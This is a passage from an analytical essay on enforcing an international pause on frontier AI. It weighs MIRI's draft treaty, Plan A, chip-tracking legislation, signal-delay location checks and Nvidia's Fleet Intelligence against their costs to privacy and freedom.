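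The limit would also affect more people than he suggests. He says that ordinary research machines with four to eight chips would fall well below it. That is true of H100s, but by his own figures, eight of Nvidia's next-generation chips have about 1,540 gigabytes of memory and the speed of about 18 H100s. A single server with eight of these chips would exceed both the old limit and the new one. Each participant in the Covenant run had at least that many, so the treaty would have required all of them to register. A rule intended for clusters of more than 16 chips would now apply to many single machines in university laboratories, and it will reach smaller machines as chips improve unless somebody raises the limit.

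Challenge inspections have a good precedent, since the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Rahman thinks one successful visit could expose a whole network, because a single site may hold evidence of the others. But an inspector needs a reason to choose a particular building, and 16 chips could be in an ordinary office, whereas a missile base is easy to recognize. If the evidence were weak, inspectors would search many innocent people's premises, and the burden would no longer be low.

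### Why he rejects watching the internet

Monitoring internet traffic would be ineffective. Almost all traffic is encrypted, so the authorities could see only how much data each connection carried and where it went. Rahman calculates that a site in a large illegal run could send less data than an average American home connection can carry. Seferis and Fist were more hopeful about detecting such traffic, but they were considering cloud companies examining their own customers. A national system would have to collect records on every household and would still probably miss the run.

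Bandwidth caps would hurt evaders far more. In Rahman's simulation, a cap of 10 megabits a second would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run to about $2.8 billion, some 90 times the cost at 100 megabits. But the cap would apply to everybody, and it would cut the average American download speed, now 310 megabits a second, by about 97%. Rahman considers this politically unacceptable, and he doubts that any milder cap could keep a determined evader from getting a faster connection.

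So only the caps fail mainly because of their effect on the public. He rates the burden of traffic monitoring as only "medium", even though it would create a record of every subscriber's communications. He also says more research might find a detection method that works. If it did, his ratings would not clearly rule out monitoring the whole population.

Rahman also recommends ordinary intelligence work, including informers, satellites and checks on suspicious purchases, but he gives these methods no burden rating. Financial checks should work against someone buying $3.8 billion of hardware. They are much less promising at $1.6 million, which many businesses spend on equipment without attracting attention. The treaty's threshold is therefore the cheapest to cross and the hardest to police, and a government that took it seriously would be under pressure to look more closely at small purchases.

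### Watching researchers

MIRI thinks controlling chips is not enough, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If the requirement kept falling, home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all home computers, and say that trying would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

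The draft treaty would restrict AI research, in the hope that governments would have to monitor only thousands of specialists rather than billions of computer owners. The restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and decentralised training that could escape monitoring. The agency would class each type of restricted work as controlled, meaning that officials could review it, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

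Most of the research behind the public training runs over the internet would probably fall under these rules. The researchers published it openly, and much of it helps people with modest equipment train ordinary models. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could immediately change what the rules cover, so a doctoral student's legal project might become forbidden in the middle of a term. The change would last thirty days unless the council approved it for longer.

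Enforcement would begin with a national agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work or now do similar work, and governments would track where these people worked. Some organisations would have auditors from both countries on their premises. Officials from a researcher's own government could sit in on an interview to prevent misconduct. That might protect an American questioned by Chinese officials, but a Chinese dissident who had fled abroad might still have to answer those officials' questions.

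How many people this would involve depends on where the authorities stop. Scher and colleagues offer several counts:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

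The treaty's drafters think it may be feasible to monitor a large share of the top researchers. They also concede that an unfamiliar approach to AI might need only a few people and commonly available hardware. Those people might not be on any list of leading experts, so each unexpected advance would be a reason to monitor less prominent people. A programme that began with 5,000 well-known specialists could in time include students and hobbyists.

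Scher and colleagues point to several precedents for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, even by someone at a private company. Officials can forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions, and until 1996 the government controlled exports of encryption as if it were a weapon. The International Science and Technology Center took a more generous approach, finding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. But authorities could also control the rare materials and large facilities needed to build a bomb. Much AI research needs only a computer and published papers, so enforcement would depend more on watching what people read, write and discuss.

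Penalties might have to be severe. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could consider expanding the definition of crimes against humanity to include deliberate attempts by researchers to build superintelligence. They call the research ban regrettable and hope to keep it narrow. Yet judging by the growth rates in Rahman's simulation, the ban would only slow progress. Software would still improve by half each year despite the interviews, auditors and informants.

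### The risk of permanent tyranny

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously think enforcing a long halt could be worse than those dangers. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

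Two opponents of a long pause warned of lasting global tyranny. One argued that countries would have strong reasons to cheat. Some still act as tax havens because it pays, despite repeated efforts to stop them, and a country that developed advanced AI while others waited might gain far more. A halt would therefore need very strong international coordination, probably a world government. As training became cheaper, that government would have to monitor ever more people. It would also have to suppress new algorithms, which often come from small experiments and published papers, so its police would be restricting what most people consider free speech. Eventually it would need something like Bostrom's freedom tags.

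He also doubted that a temporary pause would stay temporary. In 2011 Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. He thought that if regulators demanded proof that an AI was safe, nobody might be able to supply it for decades. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He also expected that a police state would damage a society's culture long after it ended, as communist rule still affects politics in eastern Germany.

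The other opponent thought a worldwide pause was unlikely to succeed. She also thought success would be worse than failure, because the institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which she regarded as itself an existential catastrophe. Neither argument is absolute. The first critic accepted that a global police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence for one was strong enough.

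Scher and colleagues concede part of this, saying that a government could abuse the treaty's centralised computing, its monitoring of training runs and its tracking of researchers. But they argue that continuing the race would be much worse. If a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and they could use it to make their rule permanent. A halt would give governments time to prevent that. In the meantime, shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

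The danger that a small group could rule through a superintelligence is real, and the critics have to count it too. But the reply fits awkwardly with MIRI's other views. The group could rule this way only if the superintelligence obeyed them, and MIRI doubts that anyone will soon know how to build one that does. If MIRI is right, the race will probably end in extinction, so the risk of tyranny matters less when comparing the race with the treaty. MIRI's own case for the treaty therefore has to depend mainly on extinction, and the argument about concentrated power should appeal more to readers who think AI will be fairly easy to control.

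The reply also compares the treaty only with an unrestrained race. Governments could instead supervise the largest developers, limit what any company or official may do with powerful AI, or register large clusters without interviewing researchers. Some of these policies might prevent a private takeover with less new surveillance. MIRI would answer that these policies would not stop somebody from building superintelligence. That may be true, but it is again the argument about extinction.

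The proposed safeguards would protect governments better than citizens. Shared control lets the United States and China restrain each other, but either could still use its chip register or its list of researchers against people at home. The two governments could also amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Its main articles restrict the creation of more capable AI but leave governments free to use existing models for censorship or surveillance. If most of a country's AI chips were in monitored buildings, its rulers could also decide much more easily who could use them.

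Still, the treaty as drafted is far from a global police state. It would not record conversations in people's homes, and most people do not own a cluster large enough to register. Countries would keep their own governments, so it would not create the political unification that Caplan feared most. They could withdraw with a year's notice, but would have to give up their large clusters and might face sabotage or military strikes if they resumed forbidden work.

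The critics' argument gets stronger the longer the halt lasts. If software keeps improving by 50% a year, then after ten years it will take about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model that needs 10^24 today. One unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could do that in about a month, compared with five years today.

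## Plan A and the problem of consumer hardware

Better algorithms will make small clusters steadily more capable, so any system for tracking AI chips may be useful for only a limited time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, treats this as a deadline in *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026. The scenario's "Plan A" is a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two governments would have to finish the most important safety work while they could still find nearly all the chips.

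The group recommends Plan A but does not expect it to happen. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the group puts the plan's chances at 3% to 15%. The group has kept promoting it, releasing a one-page policy summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee at the end of that month.

### Finding 98.5% of the chips

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, contributed some text to Plan A, though the group does not list him as an author. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the tracking would work. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The American and Chinese governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. To find chips already in use, they would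 start with data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

The chips would then move to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country could audit the other. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. His second post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), lists the other duties. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove they were running the code they claimed. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely (the next section explains how).

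The missing 1.5% comes to about 235,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's count of 15.7 million in the world. At half their rated speed, that many H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times California's threshold. One secret project would be unlikely to control all the missing chips, though the world's stock will have grown before any deal. Even so, Plan A leaves room for hidden training runs far larger than anything MIRI would allow.

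The AI Futures Project accepts this because it calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Its plan only requires that a hidden project stay well behind the legal ones. MIRI's treaty has a harder goal, because it is meant to stop anyone from reaching a particular level of capability.

Alexander gives two other reasons for the deadline. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, as New START did this year, so a deal that needs to last fifty years may not. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and an AI that now needs a data centre the size of a city may later need only the hardware of a university department. Once that happens, he writes, deals between governments that distrust each other become impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks this will take no more than a few decades.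 He believes the process can be slowed with little sacrifice, but that stopping it entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth.

### How many phones would it take?

Plan A mostly leaves consumer hardware alone. Alexander reports the group's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's current phones and computers. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many machines, but not secretly.

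The estimate would become less reassuring if people owned much more hardware. The plan suggests two responses if production seemed on course to reach about twice its current level. Governments could cap total production and let manufacturers trade permits, or manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Governments could also combine the two by capping only the old designs. At present growth rates, Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s, which implies growth of about 8% a year. An economic boom driven by AI would make production double sooner.

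Alexander does not give the assumptions behind the 5% to 10%, but the figure can be roughly checked. He puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. If he means Covenant-72B, a frontier run takes about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the world has eight billion phones and computers, and 5% of them work on the run for 100 days, each of those 400 million devices would have to average about 140 billion operations a second. That is roughly 1/3,500 of the output of an H100 at half speed, and many ordinary laptops can theoretically perform over a trillion operations a second. So Alexander must either be allowing for very heavy losses or be referring to a much larger run. Heavy losses are plausible, since small chips have little memory and home connections are slow, but nobody has tried anything on this scale.

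Phones and computers also vary widely in speed, which an average over all of them hides. A powerful gaming card is about a fifth as fast as an H100. Running at 40% of their rated speed, about 700,000 such cards could finish the same run in 100 days if there were no further loss of efficiency. If they lost as much efficiency as Epoch AI extrapolates for 10,000 sites, the run would take about four million cards, or 1% of the 400 million devices. Fitting a frontier model onto them would be a serious engineering problem, and four million cards would be very hard to assemble unnoticed. But a government wanting early warning would learn more from sales of gaming cards than from the total output of phones and laptops.

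Existing law places few limits on such cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* finds that some American-designed gaming cards are suitable for some heavy computing work and largely exempt from export controls, so they could substitute for data-centre chips. Alexander reassures readers that an H100 costs $40,000, so any cheaper device they own can't contain one. Readers can use this test to work out whether Plan A's main rules would apply to their computer today, but a regulator would need other information to judge what the computer could do.

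### A limit that keeps shrinking

Production of consumer hardware is the slower trend compared with improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in required computation. At that rate, doubling the world's consumer hardware has the same effect as about eight months of better algorithms. Even if production stopped, the share of today's phones and computers needed to match today's frontier model would fall from 5–10% to about 0.6–1.1% in two years.

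The same arithmetic applies to MIRI's limit of 16 chips. To keep a fixed capability equally hard to reach, governments would have to divide the limit by three every year. The table also includes a tenfold rate, only to illustrate faster progress. The last column starts from $500,000, which Scher and colleagues give as the approximate price of 16 H100s in 2025. It combines the threefold rate with Alexander's figure that the price of computing power falls by 30% a year.

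| Years from now | Limit in H100s, threefold progress | Limit in H100s, tenfold progress | Cost of the hardware at the limit, threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.6 | $117,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.16 | $27,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.016 | $6,400 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0016 | $1,500 |

With threefold progress each year, the limit falls to one gaming card after four years. With tenfold progress, it falls below that level before the end of the second year and would cover most laptops by the fourth.

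The limit is meant to make a forbidden training run take too long. Four years from now, a teenager with one gaming card would still need about five years to finish such a run at 40% of the card's rated speed, as long as 16 H100s need today. Ten cards, however, would need only six months. A government that wanted to keep its present margin of safety would have to register the owners of single cards.

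There is more time for a model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running for a year can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a five-hundredth of that. With threefold progress a year, they could train a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP models a little under six years from now, and one gaming card could do so in just under ten. With tenfold progress a year, the H100s could do it in under three years and the gaming card in under five.

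Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to stop this trend, because they consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

These calculations probably overstate what small machines can do. They count operations but ignore memory, and a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than an H100 can hold. Better algorithms also may not help everyone equally. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant defended Plan A by claiming, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it helps only people with a lot of computing power. If that figure is roughly right, consumer hardware will become dangerous much later than the table suggests.

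Progress could also speed up. Plan A would allow millions of AIs as capable as top human experts, and a commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that such a world could go many years without producing superintelligence. The plan tries to prevent this by keeping dangerous research methods out of use and making publicly available AIs bad at AI research. If that failed, the AIs might find the algorithms that make home computers dangerous well before the plan's deadline.

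### Secret research or public research

To handle new algorithms, MIRI would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead let AI companies continue their research but make them publish it. Outsiders could then see what the companies were doing and object to it, and regulators could ban methods they considered unsafe.

One participant in the forum discussion thinks researchers may well discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Publishing it could be fatal, he argues, because rules for giant data centres would no longer help. He would give advanced AI knowledge only to people with security clearances, as the United States does with nuclear weapons research. He would also station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

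A member of the Plan A team replied that the plan does include significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. But he was open to stricter rules if there were political support and some way to limit the harm. Another participant said that secrecy might keep an extremely efficient algorithm from hobbyists and terrorists but would not save the treaty. If both governments had officials in every laboratory, both would learn of the algorithm, and each could then run it on hidden machines without the other knowing.

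A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, preferred to restrict the chip supply much more heavily and let algorithms improve. He thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. This approach would require less control over what researchers say, but it relies on hardware staying scarce, and billions of people already own some.

### When it is enough to stay behind

Pilz, Heim and Brown are more hopeful about algorithmic efficiency. They argue that the largest developers benefit from it too, so small training runs may stay behind the frontier even as they become more capable. A company with 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times as much computing power as someone with 16. If a new method makes everybody's chips three times as productive, the ratio is still 6,250.

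This is reassuring when the danger comes from competition. A country that wants to dominate its rivals needs better AI than theirs, so a hidden project with old chips is not much of a threat to a government with far more powerful systems. A lead also helps defenders, because if the largest developers are the first to build a model that can find serious software flaws, they can repair many of those flaws before a home-made model can exploit them. In the calculation above, 16 H100s took almost six years to catch up with a 10^26 FLOP model, which gives defenders useful warning.

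A lead in AI capability helps much less when defence is slow or very expensive. If a model helps someone make a pathogen that kills millions, a better model elsewhere does nothing for the victims unless it has already helped to provide vaccines, air filters or some other protection. This is Bostrom's Type-1 case, in which one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The same applies to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Absolute capability matters in both cases, so the shrinking limit in the table is the right way to think about them.

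A pause also weakens Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument that large developers stay ahead because they use each new method on more chips than anyone else. If the law forbids large developers to train more capable models, they stop advancing, while people with hidden or unregistered hardware continue to catch up. Plan A would pause AI development in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts and might keep it there for about ten years. The longer the pause lasts, the closer small runs can get to that level. The AI Futures Project wants to suppress algorithmic progress partly for this reason, and its calculation that a covert project would need more than a decade must depend on how well that suppression works.

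Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training a model from scratch, because somebody else has already done the initial training. Fine-tuning an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula. The original training run took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, around 150,000 times as much. A gaming card running at 40% of its rated speed could do the fine-tuning computation in about six days, although the model would not fit in its memory without compression or other shortcuts. A compute threshold low enough to catch this would also cover a lot of ordinary student work.

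To address this, Plan A would have the United States and China bar companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, though according to Alexander nobody would search for existing ones. He thinks such models may be disappearing anyway, because companies are unlikely to give away a product that cost $10 billion to train. But he also expects open models to match Anthropic's restricted Mythos model within 6 to 12 months if trends hold. If he is right, the ban would still limit how powerful open models become, but people would already have copies of models at least as capable as Mythos when the ban begins and could keep modifying them at home.

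### Drug regulations and the "global panopticon"

Alexander wrote his second post to answer several critics who had called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". He separates what a regulation does to the product from what its enforcement does to everyone else. A ban on cocaine keeps cocaine from people who enjoy it, but it has also led to police raids without warning, stop-and-frisk searches and powerful cartels. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by a few per cent, which falling costs would soon cancel out. He sees no reason for its enforcement to affect ordinary people, because there are few chip factories and few large buyers.

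Alexander's main comparison is with American rules for prescription drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies have to register, accept inspections and guard their stock, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Alexander concedes that the rules waste doctors' time and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and life has not turned into a panopticon. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate than pills. He writes that regulation would make the chip industry more annoying to work in, moving it from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th, though a footnote makes clear that this is a guess. His own estimate was from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert suggested the 20th to the 95th.

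The comparison works well for factories and data centres, but less well for consumer hardware. Inspecting a few hundred companies is normal government work and would reveal little about anyone's private life. But Alexander's own example of a harmless regulation includes a government database of the drugs individual patients take. A similar database for gaming cards would name many millions of people, nearly all of whom bought the cards to play games.

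Alexander replies that Plan A would not need such a file. Nobody would take away people's laptops or require licences for them. If hardware production grew too fast, buyers would at most pay a tax until manufacturers could sell chips that don't train AI. A production cap or a tax is much less intrusive than watching what people do with their computers.

Redesigned chips are a bigger problem than he acknowledges. Graphics and AI both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers, so a chip that could not do this would be useless for games too. Manufacturers could leave out the parts that make AI training fast, which would raise the cost of training without preventing it. Or they could build a chip designed to detect AI training and block it. That chip would inspect its owner's work and enforce a rule the owner might not have agreed to, and a later government could ask manufacturers to block more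 activities. Older machines would still work, and people who objected to the new ones would have a reason to keep them.

Alexander also argues that much heavier surveillance already exists and hardly anyone complains. Banks know where their customers buy sandwiches. In January 2026, as part of a policy of selling some chips to China, the Trump administration required chip makers to verify their customers and make sure those customers verified their own. OpenAI banned a user for troubling posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The company decided against it, and months later the user killed eight people in Canada. Alexander considers it bizarre, compared with this, to call secure data centres a dictatorship.

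He is right that the critics are inconsistent if they object only to Plan A. But these examples also show how easily surveillance expands once companies hold the data. OpenAI had the conversations because it runs the computers that process people's questions, and Plan A would move far more of the world's AI use into a small number of monitored buildings.

### Who could read the conversations?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by a different writer, focuses on this danger. To verify what the chips are doing, the plan would give governments physical access to readable data passing through nearly all of them, including the questions people ask AI systems and the answers they receive. The AI Futures Project expects almost the whole economy to depend on AI, so whoever could read this data could follow how people run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. The critique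 compares this to giving the government access to every file on everyone's computer.

Plan A does include a privacy rule called zero data retention, which forbids AI companies to store consumers' questions. Alexander counts it in the plan's favour, and says it may be the only way to stop companies monitoring chats as OpenAI does. But the critique reports that it would fully protect only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide. Up to 100 million more could operate under a weaker, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion with no such protection. If all three allowances were full, about 99.9% of the computing power would have no guarantee of privacy. (The world's present 15.7 million H100-equivalents would nearly all fit within the middle category, so the protection looks thin mainly in the much richer future that the plan describes.)

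The plan gives each country powerful means to punish the other for breaking the deal, but according to the critique, it has no comparable way to make either government respect its own citizens' privacy. A government could drop the privacy rule and the rest of the system would still work.

Better engineering might help. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes equipment that would reveal only information both sides had agreed on in advance. Confidential data would never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form. This would protect well against foreign inspectors but less well against the host government, which could send in the police or change the law on what the equipment may disclose. The design is at an early stage, and the paper still asks readers to find flaws in it.

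In reply to the critique, a member of the Plan A team argued that surveillance would be worse if the AI race continued, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about how they used it. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with zero data retention for a much larger share of AI use. He thought the risk that governments would adopt a more authoritarian version applied equally to every other plan.

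The second answer is a substantial concession, since it means two of the features critics dislike most are not essential. The last is less convincing. Although any plan can go wrong, Plan A would first gather nearly all the world's AI chips into buildings that two governments can inspect, which would give those governments more to misuse than a plan that left the chips where they were.

Another participant in that discussion argued that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a variant that differs only in giving the power to whoever carries it out. He said the governments in charge will always prefer that variant. He saw no reason for China to agree to Plan A with privacy when it could have Plan A without it, and he doubted that American voters would follow the issue closely enough to insist on privacy.

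Alexander similarly worries that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models but leave out the requirement that companies publish their algorithms, which is supposed to spread power more widely. Legislators could make the two harder to separate by writing them into the same law, so that inspectors lost their powers if the publication and privacy rules lapsed. This safeguard largely depends on the government obeying its own courts. If it stopped, the law would do little to restrain it, and the chips would already be in the monitored buildings.

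## Location checks on AI chips

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both need governments to know where AI chips are, but after a chip has passed through a few resellers, even its maker may not know where it is. In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law that would make American companies keep better track of the chips they sell abroad. Engineers have also proposed stronger controls, such as chips that stop working without a current licence and chips that can prove what they have computed. These would catch more, but whoever held the keys would have some power over every machine containing such a chip.

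### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling AI chips to China. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips there in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reproduces its main clauses. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced chip that goes abroad, to allow reliable checks on whether the chip had ended up in a forbidden country. The mechanism need not be electronic. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists inspections of the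 buyer's premises, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and signals to a trusted server. It also lets the department accept other methods.

The bill leaves out consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and covers only chips that go abroad. It would therefore not help find gaming cards or a secret cluster inside the United States.

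Supporters in both parties argue that reliable checks would let the United States sell more chips to friendly countries without accidentally supplying China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

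The Act gained support in November after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in early December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law but had not yet done so.

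Rehman, who claims no legal experience, thinks the bill is too weak. It would require "periodic" inspections but not random ones, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. It would also give the department two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, which could delay them until about 2030.

Two related measures focus on people. One is the January 2026 export rule whose customer checks Alexander mentions. Under this rule, the Commerce Department considers licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says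 it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Officials still have to decide which buyers are acceptable, even when a customer check can establish who they are.

The other is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, the reward scheme that Rahman wants to copy for illegal training runs. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants would receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not punish staff who made one. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but the House had yet to pass it. An employee may know who is using a chip, which no location check can establish. Because the reward is a share of a fine, it gives people less reason to invent accusations than a flat payment would.

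### Finding a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server times the reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the time gives the limit:

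maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the maximum to about 1,000 km.

Cables take indirect routes, and the equipment along the way adds delays. Both make a chip seem further away than it is, never closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but a chip that replies slowly could be near or far.

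The nearest part of mainland China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip in mainland China would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out that location. An equally fast reply to a server in Hanoi would not, because much of southern China is within 1,500 km of Hanoi. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains that inspectors can narrow the area by combining several servers. CAIS Action Fund claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). By the formula, a single server could locate a chip that precisely only if it received a reply through fibre in under 0.8 milliseconds, so the system would need servers close to most data centres.

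In *Chip Wall*, Shao (2026) covers two other ways to locate a chip. The chip can report its own position, or an observer can infer it from the layout of the network. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that both are easy to fake, and that measuring signal delays is complex and often too unreliable to find a precise location. Export officers mostly need to know the country, so the lack of precision is a smaller problem. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that timed signals were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

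The check locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. It also doesn't show what happens between checks, what the chip is computing or who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model.

Location checks therefore help only indirectly in finding a hidden training run. If most chips reported their positions, an unexplained cluster or a large batch that had stopped reporting would give inspectors somewhere to start, which is why Rahman rated a registry with location checks so highly. However, chips can also fail to report because they have broken or because they are in a secure data centre with no internet connection.

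Chips already sold are the biggest gap. The Act would apply when somebody exports a chip or later legally transfers it abroad, so chips already in place could stay as they are. CAIS Action Fund says working prototypes exist on H100s and that a software update could add the check. Honest owners might install it, but smugglers have no reason to.

### How Nvidia came to offer tracking

The American proposals alarmed China before they became law. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, or hidden means of outside access. In a statement a few days later,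 headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", the company argued that such controls would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

Nvidia made an exception for software that customers choose and control. In December 2025 it announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that collects data from a customer's chips and displays it in one place. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software shows where each chip is but cannot disable it. She expected it to do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

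Less than a year later, it became harder for some of them to decline. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in that region had to enrol in the program to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia made the program compulsory for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will use it to prove where their chips are when American officials audit them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how the audits will verify locations.

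TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were as fast as five H100s, together they would provide only about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity.

Nvidia offered the program as a way to save electricity and spot faulty equipment, and now requires it for export enforcement, which is a mild case of repurposing. The program also collects far more than an export officer needs, including, according to Jacobs, how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how well the links between them perform. Cloud companies can use much the same signals to recognise a training run, so an official with access to all this data could learn when a company was training a model and roughly how large the run was. CAIS Action Fund cites the data collection to reassure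 people about location checks, arguing that Nvidia's customers already accept something more intrusive. But it also means that a government could learn a great deal by asking one company for its records.

### Chips that need permission

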